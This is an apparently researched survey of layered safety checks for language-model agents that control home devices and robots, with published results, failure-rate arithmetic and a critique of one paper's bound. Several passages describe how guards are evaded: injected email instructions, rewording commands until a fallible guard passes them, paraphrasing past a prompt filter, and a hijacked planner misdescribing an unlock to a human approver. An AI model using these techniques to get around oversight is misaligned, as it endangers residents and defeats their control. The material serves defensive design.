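The "smallest distance" is the closest the car comes to an obstacle or the edge of the road during the rest of the drive, and it is negative after a collision. Suppose the car can stay at least 0.4 metres clear if it steers left, but every possible route ends in a collision if it goes straight. Going straight then has a negative value even if the next metre of road is empty. The guardrail accepts a proposed action if its value is positive and otherwise replaces it with the best alternative.

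ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of drives and failed in 18.8 percent. A version given the car's exact position and surroundings succeeded in 85.2 percent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5 percent. Pandya and colleagues also found that ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, detecting only 56 percent of the actions after which its recovery would fail.

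They compared it with a guard that could only stop the run when it detected danger. That guard had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the car could crash, but it didn't help more cars reach the goal. A real car at speed can't stop instantly. Adding a separately trained recovery driver barely improved the results, because the guard warned only when the next action would cause a crash, and by then there was often no room to turn.

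A kitchen robot's monitor likewise needs to detect an unsafe grip on a pan of hot oil while the robot can still put the pan down. ReGuard learned such recoveries by failing many times in simulation, so a home version would need a simulator that represents hot oil, people and furniture well enough. It would also need to handle the many kinds of failure possible in a household, because ReGuard's training covered only one fixed definition of failure.

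### Why prediction does not always help

The broadest test of predictive guards so far gave mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents under three conditions. In the first, agents had no predictions. In the second, they could consult another model about an action's likely consequences. In the third, a predicted violation blocked the action until the planner revised it.

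This table gives the share of simulated household tasks that each agent completed with confirmed safety:

| Planner | No predictions | Optional predictions | Predictions that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Only Gemini improved clearly. GPT-5.6 Terra's result fell by 5.5 points when it could consult predictions, although it never did so in these tasks. Either having the option changed its behaviour or results vary by several points from run to run, so the smaller differences in the table probably mean little. Blocking also more than tripled the text the models processed, from about 45,000 to 141,000 tokens per task.

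Results were better for digital work, where blocking raised the safety scores of all four planners by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, although some completed less of their work. Prediction therefore works in some cases but is unreliable as a safety measure.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in the predictions and in how the planners used them. Several models missed more risky steps when predicting further ahead, which is where a predictive guard is supposed to be useful. The models' overall accuracy could still look good because most steps were harmless and easy to classify.

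The researchers then replaced the explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score in the digital tasks was 3.5 points higher than with the real explanations, but its completion score was 10.5 points lower. The block still used the original risk judgement, so this suggests only that the explanations contributed little to safety. When the researchers reversed the judgement too, safety reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7 and the agent did so little that it broke few rules.

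### Six commands through the full stack

The following example combines DCP's checks, an authorisation gate like AuthGuard-R, a guard like RoboSafe, AegisMCP, and a heater with a thermal cut-out and an off-timer. The bedroom has no camera. The session has permission to use the heater and the siren and, in every case except the second, to unlock the door. The entries follow from the published designs, not from a test of the whole stack.

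| Command | Structural check and authorisation gate (before) | Semantic guardrail (before) | Device limit (during) | Behavioural detector (2–12 s or more after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater to 72 °C | Structural check refuses: the maximum is 25 | Receives nothing | Not needed | Has a record of a failed call |
| Unlock without permission | Structural check refuses: the token lacks the capability | Receives nothing | Not needed | Has a record of a failed call |
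| Unlock prompted by an email | Structural check accepts, gate refuses: the resident asked only for a summary | Receives nothing | Not needed | Has a record of a failed call |
| Siren off, then unlock at 2 a.m. | Both accept if the approved task covers both devices | May refuse the unlock because of the earlier step | The lock opens normally | Probably raises an alert |
| Heater on beneath a towel | Both accept | Accepts: it has no picture of the towel | The cut-out may trip as the casing heats up | Scores the call as ordinary |
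| Heater on, thermostat stuck at 17 °C | Both accept | Accepts: the room appears cold | The timer ends the heating, and the cut-out trips if the heater overheats | Scores the call as ordinary |

The first two commands fail within milliseconds, without a language model. The email case depends on the authorisation gate, which is not one of Yang's three layers. Without that gate, the guard model would receive an unlock command together with a request to summarise an email. It might detect the mismatch, but if it didn't, the door would open before AegisMCP had scored anything.

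In the fourth case, suppose the agent silences the siren at 2:00:00 and unlocks the door five seconds later. If a batch starts at 2:00:00, AegisMCP scores both calls at about 2:00:12, when the door has been unlocked for about seven seconds. Zhan and colleagues' direct rule for unlocking at night doesn't need a full batch. Their proxy already relays every call, so a designer could apply the rule in the proxy and hold the unlock command until the resident confirms it.

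No layer would block the last two commands before the heating starts. The broken thermostat is the harder case, because a heater can make a room dangerously hot without overheating itself. A simple state check could help later. If the heater has been running for an hour and the reported temperature is still 17 degrees, either the heater or the thermometer is faulty, and either fault is a good reason to switch the heater off.

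### After a refusal

After a refusal, a planner usually proposes a different action. In the blocking condition that Zhao and colleagues tested, the planner receives the predicted risk along with the refusal, and the guard checks the next proposal from the beginning, even if only a parameter has changed. This is safer than assuming that the revised plan has fixed the problem. DreamGuard only holds or blocks actions, and Lin and colleagues leave safe replacements for future work.

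Replanning can go wrong when the suggested alternative is impossible. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household examples, a robot is pouring water in a risky situation. The planner tries a precaution that the robot can't carry out, then goes back to pouring when the precaution fails. A refusal should therefore remain in force until the danger has gone, even if the planner has tried to remove it.

Repeated attempts also wear down a guard that sometimes makes mistakes. If it wrongly accepts a hazardous command with probability *m* each time, and its mistakes are independent, then over *k* attempts:

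```
chance that at least one attempt passes = 1 − (1 − m)^k
```

If *m* is 5 percent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 14 percent after three attempts and 40 percent after ten. Repeated attempts do not weaken a fixed permission check, which blocks the tenth unlock command by the same rule as the first. With a guard model, the system needs to limit attempts across the whole task, because the planner could reset a per-command count by rewording the command.

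Hong and colleagues suggested that clear reasons for a refusal helped agents find a permitted way to finish a task. But an attacker can use the same information, and attacks on RoboGuard succeeded more often when the attacking program could read RoboGuard's rules. A designer could have the system explain a range error in full, but refuse without giving a reason when it detects a possible injected instruction.

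Some refused operations should go to a person for approval. The request should show the actual operation and its parameters, taken from the gateway, because a hijacked planner could describe "unlock the front door" as "finish the evening routine". For devices that support DCP's dry runs, it could also show the predicted result. The answer has to come through a channel that the agent cannot operate, such as a button on the wall. If nobody answers, the door should stay locked.

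People may also ignore warnings. Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard as an adviser to a driver simulated by a language model. Its warnings cut failed drives from 55 to 25 percent with an ordinary driver, but only from 68 to 57 percent with one that ignored all but urgent advice. A language model is a poor substitute for a tired resident, but the result suggests that the usefulness of a confirmation step depends on how much attention people give it. People who are asked to confirm every light switch will soon approve everything.

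### When a check gives no answer

When a guard model times out or the home loses its internet connection, a system that fails closed refuses the command, and one that fails open lets it through. AuthGuard-R fails closed if its gate crashes. Zhao and colleagues leave the outcome to each system's settings, both when a prediction fails and when the planner has used up its attempts. That is understandable in an experiment, but in a product somebody has to choose whether the system refuses or allows the command.

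AegisMCP effectively fails open, because an alert doesn't block the call. If the detector crashes, the agent can continue without anyone noticing. The gateway could at least require a regular signal from the detector and refuse night-time unlock commands when the signal stops.

Failing closed sounds like the cautious choice, but it only stops new commands. If DCP's bridge crashes while the heater is on, the command to switch it off can't get through either, and the heater keeps running. The right response therefore depends on both the command and the device:

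| Command | If a check gives no answer | What the device still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the front door | Refuse | A key outside and a handle inside |
| Turn the heater on | Refuse | An ordinary thermostat for cold nights |
| Turn the stove off | Allow | A knob that works by hand |
| Stop the robot arm | Allow | Brakes that hold the load |
| Silence the siren | Refuse | A button for the resident |

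The two commands that go through without an answer should still need a valid session, because an attacker who can stop a robot at will can also cause trouble. A device that loses contact with the gateway can't receive even these commands, so the stove also needs its own timer.

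## How the failures of the layers combine

Layers overlap when each could stop the same command, such as an injected order to unlock the door, and harm follows only if all of them miss it. Other hazards can be detected by only one layer. The range check and the behavioural detector lack the information to recognise the danger of a fork in a microwave, so a single mistake by the guard model is enough to cause harm. When each layer covers a different hazard in this way, the layers are separate, and the overall chance of failure has to be calculated differently.

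### Several chances to catch one hazard

Take 1,000 hazardous commands that a structural check, a detector and a guard model could all recognise in principle. Suppose, for illustration, that they miss 20, 45 and 5 percent of them. If the misses are independent, then:

```
chance that all three miss = 0.20 × 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0045, or 0.45%
```

The structural check lets 200 commands through, the detector misses 90 of those, and the guard misses four or five of the 90.

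In practice, the layers' failures are often not independent, meaning that a command that gets past one layer is more likely than others to get past the next. In the worst case, the two weaker layers also miss all 50 commands that the guard misses, and all 50 reach the device. The combined miss rate is then 5 percent, the same as the guard's alone and eleven times the first estimate. It can't be higher, because the guard still catches the other 950.

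A formula that works with or without independence uses the share that each layer misses among the commands that got past the earlier ones:

```
chance that all three miss = share the structural check misses
                           × share of those that the detector misses
                           × share of the rest that the guard misses
```

The detector flags an unlock command too late to stop it, so only the other two layers can block that command. Even if their misses are independent, their combined miss rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent.

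### Why published rates cannot be multiplied

The illustrative rates are close to published ones. DCP's checks missed 22 percent of the calls caused by prompt injection, AegisMCP missed 44 percent of attack sessions, and RoboSafe let through just under 5 percent of hazardous plans in its developers' test. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.5 percent, but that figure does not describe any real system.

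No command appeared in more than one of these tests. The lamp calls came from five language models and mostly contained text for a label. AegisMCP was tested on attacks that stole data or installed a malicious server in a simulated home, and RoboSafe on openly dangerous instructions to a simulated robot. The individual rates also change with the set-up. For example, RoboSafe let 15 percent of attacks cause harm in an independent test with different attacks and a newer planner.

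Even with one shared set of commands, multiplying the layers' overall rates would be wrong, because each later layer receives only what the earlier ones let through. In Yang's test, 35 injected labels passed DCP's checks. AegisMCP doesn't record the content of calls, so it couldn't distinguish an injected label from a harmless one. RoboSafe's guard checks for physical danger, and a label poses none. Both would probably miss nearly all 35, so the full stack would do little or no better on these attacks than DCP alone.

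### False blocks add up

Every layer also stops some harmless commands, and with overlapping layers a single objection is enough to stop a command. Suppose the three layers wrongly block 1, 2 and 7 percent of harmless sessions. If these errors are independent:

```
share wrongly blocked = 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.93) = 0.098, or 9.8%
```

Overlap between the layers makes little difference to the total rate of false blocks, which is 7 percent if they always block the same sessions and 10 percent if they never do. At 10 percent, a household with 50 agent sessions a day would have about five interrupted. An extra layer is therefore almost certain to add some false blocks, but its effect on missed hazards could be anything from zero to large.

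A designer could have the system block a command only when at least two of the three layers flag it. With the same illustrative rates and independent errors, false blocks would fall from 9.8 to 0.2 percent, but missed hazards would rise from 0.45 to 11 percent. Voting also makes no sense for a permission check. If the session has no permission to unlock the door, the system should block the command even if the other two layers would allow it.

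A better way to limit false blocks is to give each layer a different response. The system can block a command outright when a permission is missing, but only ask the resident when a guard model's result is uncertain.

### When each layer covers a different hazard

Bensalem and colleagues analyse separate layers in their May 2026 position paper. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Three layers check the robot's work:

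| Layer | What it checks | When it can check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Intent, policy and ethics | Before the robot observes anything | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | Whether current conditions permit the task | After the sensors report, before movement | Blocks Room 15 because of a clinical procedure |
| Functional | The movement itself | Continuously during movement | Limits the arm's force as it hands over a cup |

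Each layer passes limits down to the next. If the corridor to Room 12 is dimly lit, the operational layer allows the trip at reduced speed, and the functional layer enforces that speed. Layers also report problems upwards. If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports the obstacle and the robot needs a revised plan.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude from this timing that no design with fewer than three separately certified stages is adequate. To the objection that one program could run all three checks at the right moments, they reply that such a program contains the same three layers with hidden boundaries. This reply makes their claim partly true by definition, since any adequate design then counts as having three layers. They make a stronger practical point that an engineer can't measure how often each check fails if the boundaries are hidden.

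A run in this scheme is safe only if all three layers do their job. For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues assume that the user layer succeeds in 95 percent of runs, the operational layer in 90 percent and the functional layer in 92 percent. The simplest guarantee needs only these three numbers:

```
share of safe runs ≥ 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77
```

The three layers fail in 5, 10 and 8 percent of runs. If no two layers ever fail in the same run, 23 percent of runs have a failure, and any overlap makes that total smaller. At least 77 percent of runs are therefore guaranteed to have no failure, however the failures are related.

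The chain rule of probability gives an exact figure, but it needs to know how well each layer performs on the runs that the earlier layers handled correctly:

```
share of safe runs = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857
```

The values 0.94 and 0.96 are also assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues set them higher than 0.90 and 0.92 because they suppose that the user layer removes some plans that would cause trouble later. They state that a real deployment may or may not show this benefit, and without it the product is 0.787.

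A weak layer is harder to make up for when the layers check different things than when they overlap. For example, a better check of the caregiver's intentions would not reveal that Room 15 is closed. If faulty sensors cut the operational layer's success rate to 75 percent, the guarantee falls from 77 to 62 percent, and raising both of the other layers to 99 percent brings it back only to 73 percent.

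The inputs should be treated with some caution, since the 95 percent for the user layer is based partly on AgentSpec's perfect score with a household robot, which came from rules written for the hazards in the test. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that replacing the language model means estimating all the probabilities again. The formulas measure only safety, so a robot that never moved would score 100 percent.

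### An error in one of the bounds

Between the simple guarantee and the exact formulas, Bensalem and colleagues give another lower bound, which they call B2. It takes the simple guarantee and adds back the rate at which each pair of layers fails together:

```
B2 = simple guarantee + P(user and operational fail)
                      + P(user and functional fail)
                      + P(operational and functional fail)
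```

As printed, B2 isn't a lower bound on the share of safe runs. If all three layers fail together in 10 percent of runs and never fail otherwise, 90 percent of runs are safe. The simple guarantee is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. Each of the three pairs of layers fails together in 10 percent of runs, so B2 comes to 100 percent, which is higher than the true share.

A run in which all three layers fail appears in each of the three pairs, so B2 adds it back three times, although the simple guarantee had subtracted it only two times too many. B2 is therefore too high by exactly the rate of triple failures, which makes it an upper bound.

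The paper's appendix repeats the formula and gives a worked example in which each pair of layers fails together in 2 percent of runs and all three fail together in 0.4 percent. B2 is 0.830 in this example, which can't be a lower bound because the exact value is 0.826. The difference is the 0.4 percent of triple failures. Adding only the two largest pair rates gives a valid lower bound, which is 0.81 in this example and 90 percent, the correct value, in the earlier one.

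B2's error of 0.4 points hardly matters, but the error grows with the rate at which a single fault defeats all the layers. B2 is therefore most misleading for the systems where a designer most needs a reliable bound.

The same table contains a second inconsistency. It gives two values for the share of safe runs, 0.826 and 0.857, from formulas that are both supposed to be exact and so should agree. They differ because the inputs don't match. If the operational layer succeeded in 94 percent of the runs that pass the user layer, the two layers would have to fail together in 4.3 percent of all runs, not 2 percent.

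The supposed benefit of early filtering, the rise from 0.787 to 0.857, comes from correlated failures. If the operational layer does better on runs that the user layer handled correctly, it must do worse on the others, so the two layers tend to fail in the same runs.

### When correlation helps and when it hurts

It may seem odd that correlated failures could improve a safety figure. Two layers that each fail in 10 percent of cases show why:

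| | Failures independent | Layers always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping layers: harm needs both to fail | 1% | 10% |
| Separate layers: harm needs only one to fail | 19% | 10% |

Overlapping layers are useful because one can catch a hazard that the other misses, but they lose this advantage if their failures are correlated. When the layers cover separate hazards, any failure causes harm, so correlation helps by concentrating the failures in fewer runs.

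The comparison holds each layer's failure rate at 10 percent. A real shared fault, such as a dirty camera lens, usually raises the failure rate of every layer that depends on it, which is bad in both situations. In the formula that Bensalem and colleagues use, each layer's own failure rate stays fixed, and the risk falls as the rate of joint failures rises. They conflate this effect with that of higher individual failure rates when they warn that the true risk increases with the rate of joint failures.

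### One fault that defeats several layers

A common-cause failure is a fault that disables several protections at once. In the safety layers for a language-model agent, the most likely causes are a shared sensor, model or gateway.

Suppose two guard models check a robot's actions using the same camera. Each misses 2 percent of hazards in good light and 32 percent in the dark, and their errors are independent in any given light. If a tenth of the hazards occur in the dark, each guard misses 5 percent overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives an estimate that 0.25 percent of hazards get past both guards. But about 10 percent of the hazards in the dark get past both, which brings the actual joint rate to 1.06 percent, more than four times the estimate. The errors are correlated overall only because darkness raises both guards' miss rates.

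Layers can also fail together because they share a language model, which can be hard to notice. If the planner has never learned that a certain kind of plastic bowl melts in an oven, it may propose heating the bowl, and a guard built on the same model may well approve. Huang and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about this in their survey of robot defences. They credit a separate safety reviewer with reducing correlated errors, but later criticise such designs for relying heavily on the alignment of a single model family.

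Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models for different layers, but concede that this is only a partial remedy, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer examines the same plan. The researchers have more confidence in a barrier function, the kind of formula that slows a robot near a wall, because it can use a model of the robot's motion that shares nothing with the language model.

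The gateway is a simpler common cause of failure. DCP's bridge performs the structural checks, AegisMCP's proxy would sit on the same route, and a small home system would probably run the authorisation gate on the same computer. An intruder who took over that computer could switch off all three and delete the record of events. Zhan and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot tamper with their event recorder, and they propose signed, append-only logs to support that assumption. Such logs would help an investigator afterwards, but only a limit inside the device would still protect the people in the house.

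People can also be a common cause of failure. A maker who mistypes the heater's maximum as 52 instead of 25 will probably enter the same number in both the bridge's manifest and the device's own range check.

### The independence rule in process safety

Chemical plants have long had to decide which safeguards count as separate. Many use layers of protection analysis, in which an analyst estimates how often an event that could lead to an accident happens. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's chance of failing when needed.

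Suppose a planner orders unsafe heating ten times a year, a guard model misses one such order in ten, and the heater's thermal cut-out fails one time in a hundred:

```
10 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year, or once in a hundred years
```

The method allows this multiplication only for protections that are independent of the initial event and of each other. If the guard and the cut-out both relied on the room thermometer, the analyst could count only one of them. Counting only the guard would give one accident a year, and counting only the cut-out would give one every ten years.

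For language-model agents, the rule excludes several things that a product description might list as layers. The planner's safety training can't count as protection against the planner's errors, because both belong to the same component. It would also be hard to count a guard built on the planner's model. An alert counts only if somebody has time to act on it, which rules out AegisMCP's alert for an unlocked door. A bimetal cut-out with its own contacts does qualify, because it shares no sensor or software with the layers above it.

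The method treats failures as chance events, which is a serious limit here because an attacker doesn't choose commands at random. If a guard misses one wording in a hundred, an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time, so the miss rate for that attack is close to 100 percent. The calculation therefore suits the planner's accidental errors much better than prompt injection.

### Which layers belong in the stack

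Yang argues that a production system benefits from combining structural checks, behavioural detectors and semantic guardrails. Bensalem and colleagues propose a different set of three layers. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) proposes four levels for laboratory instruments.

| Kind of check | Yang's three layers | Bensalem and colleagues' three layers | Laboratory instruments |
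|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the command | Structural check | Part of the user layer | Schema validation |
| Permission and approval | Permissions only | User layer | Operator approval and facility policy |
| Unusual sequences | Behavioural detector | No separate layer | No separate level |
| Current surroundings | Semantic guardrail | Operational layer | No separate level |
| Physical limits | No separate layer | Functional layer | Hardware interlocks |

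The gaps matter most when the layers are separate, because a missing layer then has the same effect as one that always fails. Yang's stack has no protection against a heater whose switch has stuck closed. The stack for the care-home robot would stop the heater, but it has no detector that learns normal activity. If a resident's agent silenced the siren under one approved plan and unlocked the door under another, both plans could pass unless someone had written a rule about the combination.

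Yang is right that the three layers cover different hazards, but the expectation that each layer will catch what the previous one missed is much less convincing. This treats the layers as increasingly fine checks for the same hazards, when many hazards can be detected by only one layer and some, like the towel over the heater, by none.

The laboratory proposal is more modest. It treats schema validation as the foundation and states that instrument safety also needs interlocks, such as switches that stop a moving stage at the end of its travel. But schema validation is the only one of the four levels it provides.

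*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends independent controls that cover each other's failures. It sorts attacks into a grid of 28 cells by the part of the system they target and how slowly they develop. Seven cells have no claimed defence, and six of those are in the two slowest classes, where a monitor would need records from several sessions. The grid covers agents in general, not physical devices, and it counts claimed defences whether or not they work. Still, it suggests that adding another check on single commands would not fill the gaps in the two slowest classes.

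### A detector combined with a prompt filter

Zhan and colleagues tested a small combination of layers by adding a prompt filter to AegisMCP. The filter compares a prompt with 20 malicious phrases, such as an order to suppress the siren and then quietly unlock the door, and 20 harmless ones, such as scheduling a siren test. It uses keyword rules and a measure of similar meaning. The combined score is a weighted sum:

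```
combined score = 0.8 × behaviour score + 0.2 × prompt score
```

The paper reports that the filter improved recall when the prompt contained openly malicious wording, and that the detector remained robust to paraphrasing and translation. It shows the combined result only in a bar chart, without giving the number. The test prompts also appear to be variations on the phrases the filter learned from, which would make the openly malicious ones easy to catch.

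A weighted sum doesn't give the system two independent chances to catch an attack. With an illustrative alert threshold of 0.5, the combinations would work like this:

| Behaviour score | Prompt score | Combined score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 | No |

In the third row, the filter scores the prompt as certainly malicious, but its weight is too small to raise an alert alone. In the last row, the detector would have raised an alert by itself, but the filter's low score for the innocent-looking prompt keeps the total below the threshold. An attacker who paraphrases an instruction could therefore both avoid the filter and lower the total. Lowering the threshold would help but would cause more false alarms. Alternatively, the system could raise an alert when either score is high. Either layer could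 then catch an attack alone, but the system would produce the false alarms of both.

### Language-model review combined with barrier functions

SAFER, a system for teams of robots, combines checks that differ much more from one another (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*). One language model plans, and another reviews the plan for hazards, such as two robots using the same space or an arm that picks something up and never puts it down. The planner then revises the plan, and a separate model for each robot judges whether the next step is feasible.

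During movement, barrier functions adjust each motor command to respect a set of limits. Some limits protect the hardware, such as the maximum speed and torque of each joint. Others keep the robots away from people, obstacles and each other.

Khan and colleagues tested SAFER's planning on 40 tasks for robot arms, a quadrotor and a robot dog, working alone or in groups of up to three. Another language model counted violations of 15 risk criteria in the finished plans. With GPT-4o as the planner, plans made with SAFER had fewer violations than plans made without it in all five settings, but they still averaged about 18 per task. Switching the planner to DeepSeek-R1 within the same safety design cut the average to about 8, even though the plans were longer.

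These figures measure only the review. The judge counted violations in written plans, so a barrier function that prevented a collision during movement couldn't affect the score. Bensalem and colleagues cite SAFER to support the 92 percent success rate they assume for movement control, but a count of flaws in plans can't establish that rate. Khan and colleagues also ran hardware experiments with two robot arms and a person.

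The design also shows how two layers that seem independent can fail for the same reason. The manufacturer usually sets the joint limits, so these don't depend on the language models. But the language models also write constraints for each task, which a program translates into barrier functions. If the models leave out "keep away from the person at the table", the barrier functions may include no such limit. The robot could then hit someone even though the mathematics of the barrier is sound. A designer could prevent this by making the limits that protect people permanent and letting the language models only add to them.

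### Checks outside the model compared with instructions to it

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps more to check an agent's calls from outside or to tell the agent to be careful. Its benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 office tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them, something goes wrong with the tools, such as an error, missing data or a hidden instruction.

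Three checks run on every proposed call before it is executed. The first looks for invalid parameters, the second for a necessary step that the agent skipped, and the third for irrelevant or repeated calls. If a call fails any check, the agent receives an explanation and can retry up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

The checks improved the success rates of all six tested models, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Safety instructions in the prompt changed the rates by between −0.3 and 5.5 points, and helped less than the checks for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and caused 2 of 429 successful ones to fail. This favourable ratio supports acting on the call itself, since a check can stop a call, while a prompt instruction is just more text for the model to consider.

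Three checks examined every call, but 121 of the 151 failures remained. Some of these tasks may have failed because of the agent's final answer, which a check on tool calls can't correct. Another possible reason is that the checks' own failures share a cause. Naik and colleagues describe the checks as rule-based and structural, but all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are more like semantic guardrails than like DCP's fixed rules. Three prompts to one model are likely to miss many of the same errors.

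The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also built the scenarios and judged the results. Its verdicts agreed with people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but a problem it tends to overlook could be missing from the tasks, the checks and the scores. The test compared the checks with the instructions but did not measure both together, so we can't tell from it how much they overlap. It also involved no physical devices.

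### Measuring a complete stack

To measure a failure rate for the three layers together, researchers would have to send the same hazardous and harmless commands through every layer and record each verdict separately, even when an earlier layer had refused the command. Otherwise they would have no verdicts from the later layers on the refused commands, and could not tell how often the layers fail on the same command.

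To show with 95 percent confidence that the three layers together miss less than 0.45 percent of hazardous commands, researchers would need to test about 670 such commands and find none missed by all three layers. The commands would also have to resemble those a home or robot receives in use, because too many impossible temperatures would overstate how well the structural check works, and too many commands involving forks would do the same for the semantic guardrail.

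Tests that use only ordinary commands would reveal few shared causes of failure. The researchers would also have to cover the camera, feed a false temperature to every layer that reads the thermometer, and stop the gateway while the heater is on. To test attacks, they would need to let someone study the stack and keep trying, since a fixed list of prompts tests the layers only against attacks written without knowledge of the defence.
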